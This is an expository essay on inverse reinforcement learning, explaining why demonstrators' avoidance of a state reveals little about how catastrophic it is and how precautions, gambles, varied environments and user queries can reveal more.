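A person may also know every step of a route without thinking about where it ends. Suppose a woman sits on a bench with a reward of 0. A lane leads from it through three steps, each with a reward of −1, to a viewpoint with a reward of 10. The lane's return is 7, so at β = 1 someone who considered all of it would take it on 99.9% of occasions. If she plans only three steps ahead, she counts a return of −3 and takes it on 4.7%. After she stays on the bench ten times, a learner that assumes she plans to the end of the lane will put the viewpoint's reward below about 2.

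Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same error in a small grid with two rewards and holes in the ice. A simulated person who could plan only a few steps ahead went for the nearer reward because the other was too far away to plan for. A learner that assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational could fit this choice only by inferring that the far reward was not much larger than the near one. Over a range of simulated biases, such a learner sometimes did worse than one that ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior.

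More encouragingly, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. Some biased demonstrators also revealed more about their rewards than perfect planners did. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the learner gained almost no information. Drivers who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed, and they gave the learner about half of the available information. The learner knew exactly how far ahead each driver planned, which no learner watching real people would know.

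Even a correct model of a demonstrator's bias may not be enough to infer its rewards. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), a learner that observes an agent with hyperbolic or any other non-exponential discounting cannot learn enough about the agent's rewards to identify the best policy. This is compatible with the results of Chan and colleagues, who measured how much a learner's beliefs improved, not whether unlimited data would resolve the remaining uncertainty.

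A learner can also produce avoidance that was never in the demonstrations. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver with limited attention who drove over two patches of ice about equally often. A standard method, which assumed unlimited attention, inferred rewards from 100 of the driver's trajectories. A policy trained on these rewards drove over the first patch and largely avoided the second.

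A demonstrator may also start with a false belief and later correct it. Suppose the woman crosses the yard on her first morning, meets something dreadful, and takes the street on the next 300. For a Boltzmann learner, one visit in 301 trips fits best with a reward about 5.7 lower than the detour's. The learner would treat a reward of −1,000 as practically impossible, because nobody who knew of such a place would enter. But she did not know, so her visit is evidence only of what she expected. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the rewards of someone who is still learning to act well. It assumes either that the person's average loss compared with good behaviour shrinks towards zero, or that her choices gradually approach the Boltzmann pattern. It proves guarantees for some learning methods and shows that no guarantee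 is possible in other settings.

### Good predictions from a wrong explanation

Steinhardt and Evans warn against choosing between explanations like these by how well they predict the demonstrator, because models with very different rewards can predict almost equally well. They imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99 days out of 100, and a model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong may do worse. Avoidance is an even harder case, because a model in which the woman hates the yard and one in which she has never noticed it both correctly predict that she will take the street tomorrow.

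Their simulation of procrastination shows that a learner with a wrong model of the demonstrator can become confident in a false conclusion. Someone has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. A learner that assumes noisy but consistent planning is very sure after six days that she does not care about finishing, since a consistent planner who cared would have started at once. When she does finish, it attributes all her behavior to random noise and returns roughly to its original estimate. A learner that also considers hyperbolic discounting never becomes sure that she does not care. If the recording had stopped on the eighth day, the finished task would have been an unvisited state, and the first learner would have remained confident that she did not care about reaching it.

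### Walks missing from the record

The demonstrator may also have entered a state on a trip that the learner never sees. People who prepare demonstrations often keep only the successful ones. In an appendix to their paper on inferring constraints, Scobee and Sastry work out how this changes the record. Their method assumes that every demonstration obeys the constraints, so the record leaves out the runs in which a risky action happened to end in a forbidden state and keeps the rest.

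Suppose that in winter the woman can take a short cut across the ice on the canal, and that one crossing in five ends in the water. On 100 mornings she takes the ice 50 times and the street 50 times. Someone then deletes the ten walks that ended in the canal. The record now contains 50 walks by the street and 40 over the ice, all of them dry. This has two effects:

- The ice looks safe. If an action leads to forbidden states with probability f, the apparent probability of every other outcome is its true probability divided by 1 − f. Here the chance of a dry crossing rises from 80% to 100%.
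- The ice looks less popular than it was. Each action's frequency shrinks by a factor of 1 − f before rescaling, so she seems to take the ice on 44% of mornings instead of 50%.

The second effect makes the ice look slightly worse, but not nearly enough to offset the first. A robot that relied on this record would treat the ice as almost as good as the street, and would fall in on one crossing in five. The record would also show the canal as unvisited, although she had been in it ten times.

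Scobee and Sastry use these formulas to correct for the editing. A learner that knows how the selection works can calculate what the edited record should look like under each set of constraints and compare that with the record it has. It needs to know f from another source. With f, it can sometimes detect the editing, because forty crossings without a fall would happen by chance in only about one in 7,500 records.

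Editing the record affects the evidence from plain avoidance in a similar way. Suppose each visit to the yard has some chance of being kept in the record, while every walk along the street is kept. The table shows the evidence from ten recorded walks that all miss the yard, with a detour cost of 0.

| Chance that a visit stays in the record | How many times likelier ten misses are if the yard is terrible than if it is neutral |
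|---|---|
| 100% | about 1,000 |
| 50% | 58 |
| 10% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 1.1 |
| 0% | 1 |

A record can omit behavior without anyone intending it to. Steinhardt and Evans point out that websites hold long, detailed records of individual users, but only of what they do online. Such a record may show a student reading course notes almost every day and never show her sitting the exam. A learner that assumed the record was complete would conclude that she was not interested in exams.

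### How people allow for a filter

People can take such filters into account when they know about them. Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, had 225 online participants imagine using a robot to search another planet's rocks for a substance called plaxium. Everyone saw the same small rocks, all containing plaxium. Some participants learned that the robot's claw could pick up only small rocks, while others learned that it had chosen the first rocks to test positive for plaxium, whatever their size.

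Large rocks could not have appeared in a sample collected with the claw, so their absence is not evidence about whether they contain plaxium. With the test, their absence is evidence, because if half of the rocks with plaxium were large, the probability of getting twelve small ones in a row would be about 1 in 4,000. Participants who knew about the test were less willing to believe that large rocks contained plaxium than those who knew about the claw. The two groups did not clearly differ after two rocks, but they did after six, and more so after twelve. A Bayesian model predicts this pattern, since an absence should matter more as the sample grows.

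People were worse at allowing for rarity. If large rocks are scarce, a sample may lack them even though they contain plaxium, just as a long detour can explain why a demonstrator never visits a harmless state. In an experiment with 789 participants, Hayes and colleagues told some of them that large rocks were rare, in a ratio of about one to six. This should have shrunk the difference between the claw and the test, but there was no clear sign that it did. The difference shrank only in a further experiment, where the ratio was about one to 25 and a picture showed the two sizes of rock in side-by-side columns.

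In these experiments with rocks, participants had to answer every question about the selection method correctly before they could begin. The results therefore concern filters that have been explained to people, not whether people would suspect a filter nobody had mentioned. A learner with a folder of successful demonstrations usually hasn't been told about the filter, unless whoever made the selection also recorded how many runs they discarded and why.

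## Why avoidance does not tell bad from catastrophic

Once a learner has ruled out locked gates, oversights and missing records, it can reasonably conclude that the demonstrator avoids a state because it is bad. It may also need to know how bad. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that adds 2 to its reward but has a 1% chance of ending in X. If X has a reward of −20, the risk lowers the expected reward by 0.2, and the shortcut is worth taking. If X has a reward of −1,000, the risk lowers it by 10, and the robot should not take the shortcut. A state is *catastrophic* if its reward is orders of magnitude more negative than that of ordinary bad states.

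People avoid catastrophes, so it is tempting to think that their behaviour teaches a learner to avoid them too. Imagine a town of ten thousand people below a reservoir. In thirty years nobody has opened the sluice gates and drowned the town, so the residents' behaviour seems to show that they disapprove of drowning it. They surely do disapprove, but the record supports that conclusion only if four premises hold:

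1. The residents could have flooded the town.
2. They considered doing it.
3. People who did not mind a flood would sometimes have caused one.
4. The residents made their choices independently.

### The town below the reservoir

Only ten of the town's 10,000 residents could have flooded it, because the controls are behind a locked door and only the operators can use them. The other 9,990 would have left the same record even if they had wanted a flood.

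The reservoir's operators probably never considered causing a flood. When they adjust the flow, they choose among settings that keep the water where it belongs. If there is only a 1% chance that an operator who did not mind floods would ever have thought of causing one, no record of the operators' choices can favour dread of floods over indifference by more than about 1.01 to 1. Never having thought of it is not evidence that they find the idea abhorrent, just as never having thought of stocking the reservoir with sturgeon is not evidence that they abhor sturgeon.

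Even operators who had thought of causing a flood, and would not have minded one, had little reason to do it. Most catastrophes take effort to cause and don't help with ordinary tasks. Suppose opening the gates fully has a detour cost of 15, because it takes an afternoon of tedious work. At β = 1, an indifferent operator would open them fully on about one working day in 3.3 million. Ten operators working 250 days a year for thirty years have 75,000 working days in total, so the expected number of floods is 0.02. A record with no floods is therefore only 1.02 times as likely if the operators dread floods as if they are indifferent.

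Those 75,000 days were also not independent. The operators all follow the same manual, so their uneventful days may reflect a single decision by whoever wrote it.

The argument also assumes that a record of a flood would have survived. If a flood would have destroyed the archives along with the town, a learner would only receive records from towns that stayed dry, and those records would not be evidence of what anyone wanted.

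Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial finds no harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. *Missing data as data* distinguishes a report of zero from no report. If 99% of a city's people report no burglaries, burglary is probably rare there, but if only 10% report this and the rest don't reply, the evidence is much weaker. The reservoir's record is like a survey that ten out of ten thousand people answered.

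### Severity when every premise holds

For some catastrophes, the premises are much closer to the truth. On a two-lane road, a driver knows she can steer into any oncoming car with a small turn of the wheel. If she meets 100 cars a day for fifty years, she has about 1.8 million opportunities for a head-on collision. If she takes none of them, that is overwhelming evidence that she does not want a collision, but each further avoidance soon adds little evidence about how much she minds.

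The example with two routes shows why. Suppose a learner is comparing a reward of −1,000 for X with some milder negative reward x, and the detour cost is c. A record of N trips without a visit is practically certain if the reward is −1,000, so it is

(1 + e^(x − c))^N

times as likely under −1,000 as under x. For a ratio of 20 to 1, the learner needs

N = log 20 / log(1 + e^(x − c)).

When x is well below c, log(1 + e^(x − c)) is almost equal to e^(x − c), and log 20 is about 3, so

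N ≈ 3 × e^(c − x).

Each extra point of badness in the milder state multiplies the number of trips by about 2.7. The table gives the numbers for a detour cost of 0.

| Milder reward to tell from −1,000 | Trips without a visit needed for 20 to 1 | Time at 250 trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 62 | 3 months |
| −5 | 447 | under 2 years |
| −10 | about 66,000 | about 260 years |
| −20 | about 1.45 billion | about 5.8 million years |
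| −30 | about 32 trillion | about 130 billion years |

The numbers are so large because only a visit to the state could distinguish the two rewards, and the learner again has to wait until about three visits would be expected.

The driver's 1.8 million opportunities put the reward of a collision below about −13 by this standard, but they are almost no help in distinguishing −20 from −1,000,000. Even the −13 bound relies on the generous assumption that she decides afresh at every oncoming car. If she decides once a day to drive normally, the bound is about −9.

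The noisy model gives a worse estimate if the driver has an accident. Suppose a unit of reward is one minute of delay, and she has one head-on collision in her 1.8 million opportunities. The model treats the collision as a choice, so the best-fitting reward for it is about −14. A learner using this value would choose a certain collision over a 15-minute delay.

Watching more people helps only a little. If eight billion people with the same rewards each made one new choice a day, a learner could tell a reward of −20 from one of −1,000 in less than a day. Telling −30 from −1,000 would take about 11 years, and telling −40 from −1,000 would take about 240,000 years.

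The problem is worse with more careful demonstrators. With a rationality parameter of β, the number of trips needed is about 3 × e^(β(c − x)), so when β doubles, telling −10 from −1,000 takes 1.45 billion trips instead of 66,000. A careful demonstrator's avoidance is stronger evidence that X is bad, but she makes fewer of the mistakes that would show how bad it is.

The learner needs substantially fewer trips only if the route through X is more tempting. If that route were better than the plain one by 15 apart from X itself, so that c was −15, the learner could tell a value of −20 from one of −1,000 in 447 trips. To learn in this way that a state is as bad as −1,000, it would have to see someone turn down a benefit of nearly 1,000, and few people ever receive such an offer.

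### Why unlimited data is little comfort

The identifiability theorems show that a learner with unlimited data can recover rewards up to some ambiguities, which seems to contradict this. But Cao and colleagues characterise the rewards that can be inferred from a known policy, and treat estimating that policy from recorded actions as a separate problem. To apply their characterisation to X, a learner needs the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator enters X. If she never enters it, her observed frequency is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

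A common fix is to pretend the record contains half a visit to X. With a detour cost of 0, this gives X a reward of about −9.9 after 10,000 trips and −14.5 after a million. The estimate depends on how long the learner watched, not on how bad X is.

The theorem is still true, but the length of record it requires depends on the reward, so for any finite record there are rewards too low for the learner to distinguish. Cao and colleagues remove the remaining ambiguity by observing a second policy, but this does not solve the problem. Their calculation uses the ratio of the probabilities that the two policies assign to each action, and if neither demonstrator ever entered X, the estimated ratio for entering X is zero divided by zero.

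Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a guarantee for finite records, but the number of demonstrations it requires grows as the curvature of the learner's objective shrinks, where curvature is how sharply the fit worsens as an estimate moves away from its best value. In the example with two routes, at β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing through X. This is about 0.7% when the reward of X is −5, 0.0045% when it is −10, and 2 in a billion when it is −20. The guarantee therefore requires about 22,000 times as many demonstrations at −20 as at −10.

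A better algorithm would not avoid this limit. For deterministic worlds in which the noisy model is exactly right, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no method can improve on their rate of error by more than logarithmic factors. The limit does not affect a robot that only copies the driver on her usual road, because it can do so equally well whether it believes a collision is worth −20 or −1,000.

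Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, ran into this problem in a simulation. Their world is a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one side and a goal at the end of the cliff. Falling off ends the run with a very large penalty, reaching the goal earns a moderate reward, and every action carries a small penalty. They generated 10,000 runs from a simulated agent and gave them to a method that provably recovers the reward from unlimited data. The method correctly infers that there is a cliff and a goal, but it "massively underestimates" the penalty for falling. They think it probably needed far more runs.

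By the formula, even if each run had given the agent four chances to step off the edge, with only the fall at stake, 40,000 chances without a fall would suggest a penalty of at least 9.5 at β = 1. Showing that the penalty was at least 20 would have taken about 36,000 times as many runs.

### Two sisters with the same record

Two people can therefore leave identical records even though a state would be unpleasant for one and catastrophic for the other. Suppose two sisters work in the same office and can walk there along a street or, in the same time, along a hedge with beehives. One sister dislikes bees, so the hedge has a reward of −10 for her. The other could die of an allergic reaction to a sting, so it has a reward of −1,000 for her.

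Over ten years of work, or 2,500 mornings, the sister who merely dislikes bees has an 89% chance of never walking along the hedge, and the allergic sister will never do so. Suppose a learner starts with a 50% probability that each sister has the allergy. If neither ever walks along the hedge, that probability rises only to 53% for each of them. If the council then closes the street, a robot guiding them to work has the same reason to send either sister past the hives. The allergic sister may take the precaution of carrying an adrenaline injector, but a record of routes does not include it.

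A learner could also make the opposite mistake of treating every avoided state as potentially fatal. It would then keep the other sister away from a hedge that she would willingly put up with when the street was closed.

### Oxygen

The sisters' walks at least reveal that neither likes the hedge. People also want oxygen in the atmosphere, but their behaviour does not reveal this preference at all. Shah and colleagues point out that the oxygen is there "in spite of" human action, which is why their algorithm would miss the preference.

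Alice could have broken her vase, but nobody has ever been able to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. The oxygen would be there whether or not people valued it, so its presence has the same probability under every reward function.

A learner that looked harder for evidence might even draw the wrong conclusion. People burn wood, gas and petrol every day, which uses up a little oxygen. If the learner's model included the amount of oxygen but not the warmth and transport that people get from burning fuel, the learner could explain their behaviour as a slight preference for less oxygen.

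Shah and colleagues say that the limitation matters little for household robots but may become important for more capable AI systems. A household robot cannot change the atmosphere, so it does no harm if it has learned nothing about the atmosphere's value. A system that could change the atmosphere could reach states that no demonstrator has been able to reach, and a record of what people do does not show how good or bad those states are.

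### Good states that nobody has reached

If never having done something showed that people disapproved of it, we would have to conclude that they disapproved of many good things. Nobody in 1700 had an operation under ether, for example. A learner with a complete record of that year's surgery would find thousands of patients in agony and none under anaesthetic. If it applied the argument about the flood to this record, it would conclude that the patients preferred the pain.

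Patients in 1700 could not have chosen ether, because no surgeon offered it. Their behaviour is therefore equally likely whether anaesthesia has a reward of 1,000 or −1,000. But when people can reach a state and know what it is like, they will visit it often if it is very good, so avoidance can show that a state is not good.

Even when a record gives no reason to prefer either conclusion, one mistake may be much worse than the other. Suppose a robot could enter a state that no one has ever entered, and it believes the state has a 99% chance of a reward of 5 and a 1% chance of a reward of −1,000. The expected reward for entering is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −5. If the robot stays out of a good state, it misses a reward of 5, but it can usually ask someone and come back later. If it enters a catastrophic one, it may have no chance to correct the mistake.

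An arbitrary change may also be more likely to do harm than good. Shah and colleagues argue that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot is more likely to spoil them by acting than by doing nothing. Nobody arranged the atmosphere, but people evolved to breathe it, so most large changes to it would hurt them too.

Caution is not always the better choice, however. If the unreached state is an untried treatment for a dying patient, avoiding it may do as much harm as any mistake the robot could make by trying it. How a learner should weigh these risks depends on its prior and cannot be determined from the demonstrator's avoidance alone.

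### But everyone knows that floods are bad

Everyone knows that the residents do not want their town flooded, but that knowledge does not come from the operators' 75,000 uneventful days. In all that time, nobody flooded the town or stocked the reservoir with sturgeon. Anyone who looks at this record will say that the flood would be terrible and the sturgeon would be harmless. Since the record is the same for both, the difference between these judgements must come from something else.

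The dry record is 1.02 times as likely if the operators dread floods as if they are indifferent. By Bayes' rule, a learner that began 50% sure that they dread floods would therefore end about 50.6% sure, and one that began 99.9% sure would still be 99.9% sure. That confidence comes from the prior, or from evidence such as news of floods elsewhere, what the residents say about floods, and the fact that people drown. A learner that can use this evidence may know as much about floods as the residents do, with or without the record of the operators.

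Someone who wrongly believes that the demonstrations show how bad a flood is will still judge floods correctly, because people know about floods from other sources. The mistake does harm when the learner meets a state that nobody has feared, described or imagined. The demonstrators will have avoided that state as completely as they avoided the flood, but there will be no other knowledge of how bad it is.

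## What does reveal the value of unvisited states

Some behaviour does depend on how bad an unvisited state is. The sister who could die of a bee sting carries an adrenaline injector, and she would not carry it if stings were merely unpleasant. Carrying the injector is evidence of a difference between the sisters that their routes to work could not reveal.

### What a precaution costs

Let the loss L be how much worse a disaster is than carrying on as normal. A precaution that costs k and cuts the chance of the disaster by d removes an expected loss of d × L. Someone who weighs costs against expected losses takes it only if d × L is at least k, so by taking it she shows that

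L ≥ k/d.

Suppose the bother of carrying the injector is a loss of 0.1 a day to the sister, and carrying it cuts her chance of dying that day by 1 in 10,000. Since she carries it, her loss from dying must be at least 0.1/0.0001, or 1,000. A precaution she declines sets an upper limit. If the embarrassment of wearing a beekeeper's veil would be a loss of 2 a day, and the veil would cut her daily risk of dying by another 1 in 10,000, then her choice not to wear it implies that her loss from dying is at most 20,000. The learner can infer both limits without seeing anyone stung.

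Precautions and refusals of risk are both informative because a small chance scales a huge loss down to the size of everyday losses, where people's choices differ. For example, the shortcut saves 2 but has a 1% chance of ending in X. At β = 1, a demonstrator would use it on 86% of trips if X had a reward of −20, but on 0.03% if X had a reward of −1,000. If she passes it up ten times, the record is about 300 million times as likely under −1,000 as under −20. When the choice was between entering X for certain and staying out, it took 1.45 billion trips to reach a likelihood ratio of just 20.

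Precautions often come in degrees. Suppose the woman has to walk along an icy towpath beside the canal. At care level m her chance of slipping in is 2^(−m), and each level takes time worth k to her. Moving from level m − 1 to level m cuts the chance by 2^(−m), so if she reaches level m, her loss from falling in is at least k × 2^m. The next level would cut the chance by only 2^(−(m+1)), so if she stops at m, her loss is at most k × 2^(m+1). The table gives the limits for k = 1 when there are 14 levels.

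| Care level she chooses | Chance of slipping in | What it shows about her loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 50% | at most 4 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 8 to 16 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 32 to 64 |
| 9 | 0.2% | 512 to 1,024 |
| 14 (highest) | 0.006% | at least 16,384 |

Each level between the lowest and the highest determines the loss to within a factor of two, however large the loss is. The highest level gives only a lower limit, because there is no further precaution for her to decline.

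These limits assume that she always picks the best level, but the evidence stays strong if she chooses noisily. At β = 1, she picks level 9 29% of the time if her loss is 1,000 and 0.26% of the time if it is 10, so a single walk at level 9 favours 1,000 over 10 by about 110 to 1. A walk at level 3 would be stronger evidence in the other direction. Too much care wastes only a few minutes, but someone with a loss of 1,000 who walked at level 3 would lose 125 on average from slipping, and a mistake that large is practically impossible under the noisy model.

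### An expert beside a cliff

Hanslope and Aitchison built this idea into inverse reinforcement learning, using the cliff grid in which the standard method, after 10,000 runs, underestimated the penalty for falling. They point out that a young animal can learn to fear a predator from its parent's fearful response, without seeing the predator catch anything. Similarly, someone operating a robot may slow it down when a person is near.

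In their grid, each action combines a direction with a level of care, c. The agent moves as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c) and otherwise in a random direction, and the cost of a move rises in proportion to c. If a random move is equally likely to go in each of the four directions, only a quarter of the random moves made beside the cliff go over the edge, so the limits in the table would be about four times as high.

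Hanslope and Aitchison computed the best policy with 14 levels of care. This policy was more careful near the cliff and often moved away from it. They then recorded 100 simulated runs from random starting squares. The learner searched for rewards under which the agent's choices were optimal. Of these, it picked the set that maximized the total margin between each chosen action and the next best one, with no reward above 1,000. They report that the learner inferred how severe the fall was.

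They also made a version for a human player, who held a key longer to move more carefully and could see the cost of each level on the screen. One of the two researchers played ten runs. A person does not always make the same choice in the same square, so the researchers used a different method, which penalises reward functions under which the player's usual choices are not the best. The inferred rewards varied considerably, which they attributed to the small number of runs, but they concluded that the method had captured the severity of the penalty.

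A single decision about care shows how much of that severity came from the agent's behaviour and how much from the learner's assumptions. If the agent chooses level m, that level beats the one below by L/2^m − k and the one above by k − L/2^(m+1). The margin rule picks the L that makes the smaller of these gaps as large as possible, which happens when they are equal, at L = (4/3) × k × 2^m. For level 5 and k = 1, the rule estimates a loss of about 43 for any true loss between 32 and 64. The estimate can be off by about a third, and it does not depend on the assumed maximum of 1,000.

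When the agent chooses the highest level of care, there is no gap above it to limit the estimate. The gap between that level and the one below keeps growing with L, so the rule raises its estimate to the maximum of 1,000, whether the true loss is 20,000 or 20 million. The recovered penalty is therefore informative only if the agent could have chosen a higher level of care and didn't. Rerunning the method with a maximum of 10,000 would show whether the estimate came from the behaviour, because an estimate that did would not change.

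The estimate also depends on the penalty for care. With 24 squares, four directions and 14 levels, the general problem has 1,344 unknown rewards. Hanslope and Aitchison reduce these to 80 by giving each square and each action its own reward, and their derivation then treats the action rewards as fixed, which sets the scale. If the learner did not know the penalty for care, it could double every reward and every penalty without changing the best policy. This would double every margin, so the rule would keep scaling up until some value reached 1,000.

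The standard method differs from the comparison condition in more than the absence of care, since its moves always went as intended and its expert erred at random instead of acting optimally. In the human test, the loss stops falling once the player's usual choices score highest, so it can't distinguish among the many penalties that achieve this. The player also knew the true penalty and the purpose of the experiment. The result does show that care can provide information that routes lack, at least when the learner knows how much reward the expert gives up to take care. Hanslope and Aitchison suggest that a learner might infer care from how quickly people act, though this would make the amount of reward given up much harder to establish.

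### Other reasons for taking care

A precaution reflects what a person believes about the risk as well as what she would lose. If the sister thinks the injector cuts her daily risk by 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, carrying it shows a loss of only 100. A tenfold error in the learner's estimate of her belief can therefore cause a tenfold error in its estimate of the loss. Hanslope (2026), in *Catastrophic events in robotics and climate*, describes the method as one in which the expert's care varies with how likely a catastrophe seems to them.

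Dislike of risk has a similar effect. If someone pays 15 to remove a 1% chance of losing 1,000, she pays more than the expected loss of 10, and the formula would put her loss at 1,500 or more. A learner can test for this if it sees her deal with different chances of the same loss. If she would pay up to 15 to remove a 1% chance but only up to 110 to remove a 10% chance, the implied losses are 1,500 and 1,100. These should be equal, so something other than the loss is affecting her choices.

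A precaution may also guard against several harms at once. Suppose slowing down in fog costs a driver 2 and cuts her chance of denting the car by 1 percentage point. If a dent would cost her 200, the lower risk of a dent is enough to justify slowing down, so her choice doesn't show how bad she thinks dying would be. Or she may slow down only because of a speed limit, in which case her caution reflects the judgement of whoever set the limit.

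Despite these problems, a learner can use precautions to distinguish states that a record of avoidance cannot, such as the flood and the sturgeon. Suppose the town's council pays £2 million a year for inspections that cut the yearly chance of a dam failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and nobody spends anything to keep sturgeon out. The council's spending implies that it puts the loss from a dam failure at £222 million or more. A learner that infers preferences from how people have left the world can also use precautions such as the dam's spillway and the railings along the canal, without having watched anybody build them.

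People take no precautions to protect the oxygen in the atmosphere because nobody has thought it at risk, so the lack of precautions doesn't show that losing it would be a small loss. If people decline a precaution that costs k and that they believe would lower the probability of a loss by d, their choice implies that the loss is at most k/d. When d is 0, there is no upper limit. There is also no limit for a disaster that nobody has imagined, since people can't decline a precaution that has never occurred to them.

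### The same person in another world

The same person's behaviour in different circumstances is also evidence. The woman's trips to the dentist, for example, revealed more about the walled garden than her walks to work did. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that can choose the circumstances. They set aside constant shifts and changes of scale in the reward, which never affect a perfect optimiser, and focus on reward functions that fit the same behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in others.

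Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Its behaviour fits a reward at x alone, but it also fits an additional, smaller reward at a square y on some of the shortest paths. Moving the walls distinguishes these possibilities. In one maze, the agent goes to y when y is four steps away and x is eleven. With the discount factor of 0.8 that Amin and Singh use in their experiments, and ignoring any rewards on the way, this choice would show that y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, of x.

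If the learner can give actions any effects it likes, it can recover all the rewards up to a constant and a scale, and it needs surprisingly few experiments. The procedure has two stages:

1. The learner pairs up the states and lets the agent choose, in each pair, which one to stay in for ever. The winners go through to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until one best state remains. A second tournament finds the worst state.
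2. In every other state s, the agent can either stay for ever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. By halving the range of α after each choice, the learner closes in on the value at which the agent is indifferent. This value fixes the reward of s on a scale from worst to best.

One experiment can test many states at once, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the accuracy. About 30 experiments are enough for 1,000 states and an accuracy of one thousandth of the scale. The gamble, like a precaution, reveals the value of a state by showing how much risk of entering it the agent will accept in return for something else.

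Few experimenters have such power, so Amin and Singh also tested a learner that could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. The learner knew the agent's whole policy in each maze. It looked for the maze that would rule out the most candidate reward functions even if the agent behaved in the least informative way. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square averaged 0.27. The better of two methods that picked mazes at random had an error of 0.97 after 25 mazes, a level the learner reached after 16. The best result from a single maze was an error above 5. No square in the grid had a penalty, so the experiment does not show how quickly the learner would measure the value of a dangerous state.

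Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when observing noisy demonstrators with the same rewards in two environments is enough to identify those rewards. Each demonstrator's policy determines the rewards except for one unknown number per state. The two policies must imply the same reward for every state and action, so with n states and k actions, the learner has n × k linear equations in 2n unknowns. The learner can identify the rewards up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1, which leaves one degree of freedom.

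This condition is equivalent to the earlier one from Cao and colleagues, but a computer can check it. It held in a 100-square grid where one demonstrator's moves went astray 40% of the time and the other's 20%, and the learner recovered the rewards. It also held when the demonstrators differed only in their discount factors.

The learner cannot identify the rewards, however many demonstrators it watches, if the world contains something that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the rain on the woman's walks. Rolland and colleagues show that it may still be able to act well. They tested a learner in a grid where wind blew the demonstrators off course. The learner watched four demonstrators, each facing a different pattern of winds, and inferred rewards that were not the true ones. But those rewards gave the best policy in a new environment with different winds, and observing more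 demonstrators did not improve the result.

Their theorem on such transfer explains why this success does not extend to the atmosphere. Rewards inferred from one set of environments are safe to use in a new one only if the learner would learn nothing more by watching a demonstrator there. A robot that can only walk through the wind meets this condition, but a machine that could change the wind would not. A demonstrator with the same power would reveal which winds she liked by how she used it.

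Assuming that rewards are weighted sums of known features can make up for some of the missing evidence. Rolland and colleagues model a firm whose productivity changes regardless of what it does, so observing more firms would not identify the rewards. But when the learner knew that the reward depended only on sales, capital and investment, two environments were enough to recover the three weights exactly. A learner with such weights can value states that nobody has visited, as long as they are new combinations of familiar features. If the yard is bad only because it is muddy and noisy, the woman's reactions to mud and noise elsewhere will show how bad it is, but they will show nothing about a feature that occurs only in the yard.

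### Dangers that nobody will risk

Both sets of results depend on someone getting close to the danger. In Amin and Singh's first stage, the agent has to choose between staying in one terrible state and moving to another, so it must already be in a terrible state. Rolland and colleagues assume the learner knows each demonstrator's policy, so their result, like that of Cao and colleagues, does not help with a state that nobody enters in any of the environments.

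Watching the demonstrator in more environments helps only to the extent that some of them tempt her to visit X. Suppose she makes Nᵢ trips in circumstance i, where the route through X has a detour penalty of cᵢ. If visits are rare, the expected number of visits is about the sum of Nᵢ × e^(x − cᵢ), and the learner again needs this number to be about three under the milder reward. The circumstance with the smallest penalty usually contributes most of the sum. If, leaving aside the reward at X itself, the route through X was never better than the alternative by more than 15, even a thousand environments would not let the learner distinguish a reward of −100 from one of −1,000.

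Gambles avoid this problem by offering only a small chance of X, but they work only if she accepts one. If she refuses every gamble as the learner halves α twenty times, to about one in a million, the learner knows only that the gap between the best and worst states is at least a million times the gap between the best state and s. As with the highest level of care, this gives a lower limit but no upper one.

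People accept small chances of some terrible things, including death. If the woman crosses a busy road to reach a better bakery, gaining 0.5 and adding a 1 in 10 million chance of being killed, her loss from dying is at most 5 million. Changing the streets, the weather or the destination does not help reveal a state's value if people refuse every chance of it that they recognise, or if no choice open to them affects its probability.

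### Asking about states nobody has entered

A learner can also ask a user about states the demonstrator never visited. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, present a method called ReQueST that invents situations and asks a user to judge them. They illustrate the need for it with the trolley problem, in which a driver can let a train hit several people or divert it so that it hits one. If the other track was empty in every recorded case, or the train was already on the track with fewer people, then someone who wants to minimise deaths would have behaved the same way as someone who refuses to divert harm onto a person. The learner can tell them apart by asking about one case where they would choose differently.

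ReQueST first learns a simulator from recordings of random behaviour, then uses it to generate four kinds of hypothetical behaviour: cases on which its reward models disagree, cases they predict to be very good, cases they predict to be very bad, and cases unlike any the user has already labelled. The cases predicted to be very good expose mistakes in which the model rewards something the user would hate. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, the reward models are retrained, and the cycle repeats. An adjustable term keeps the situations realistic. Without it, users may not understand what they see, but setting it too high excludes the unusual situations in which catastrophes occur.

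In a simple navigation task, the method learned to classify every unsafe state as unsafe, and the agent it trained never entered one. The methods it was compared with did not learn about any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. But the users were programs that assigned labels using a known reward function. The labels also don't indicate severity, because the designer gives each of the three categories a fixed reward in advance. The agent will treat a dented bumper and a death as equally bad, since both are labeled "unsafe".

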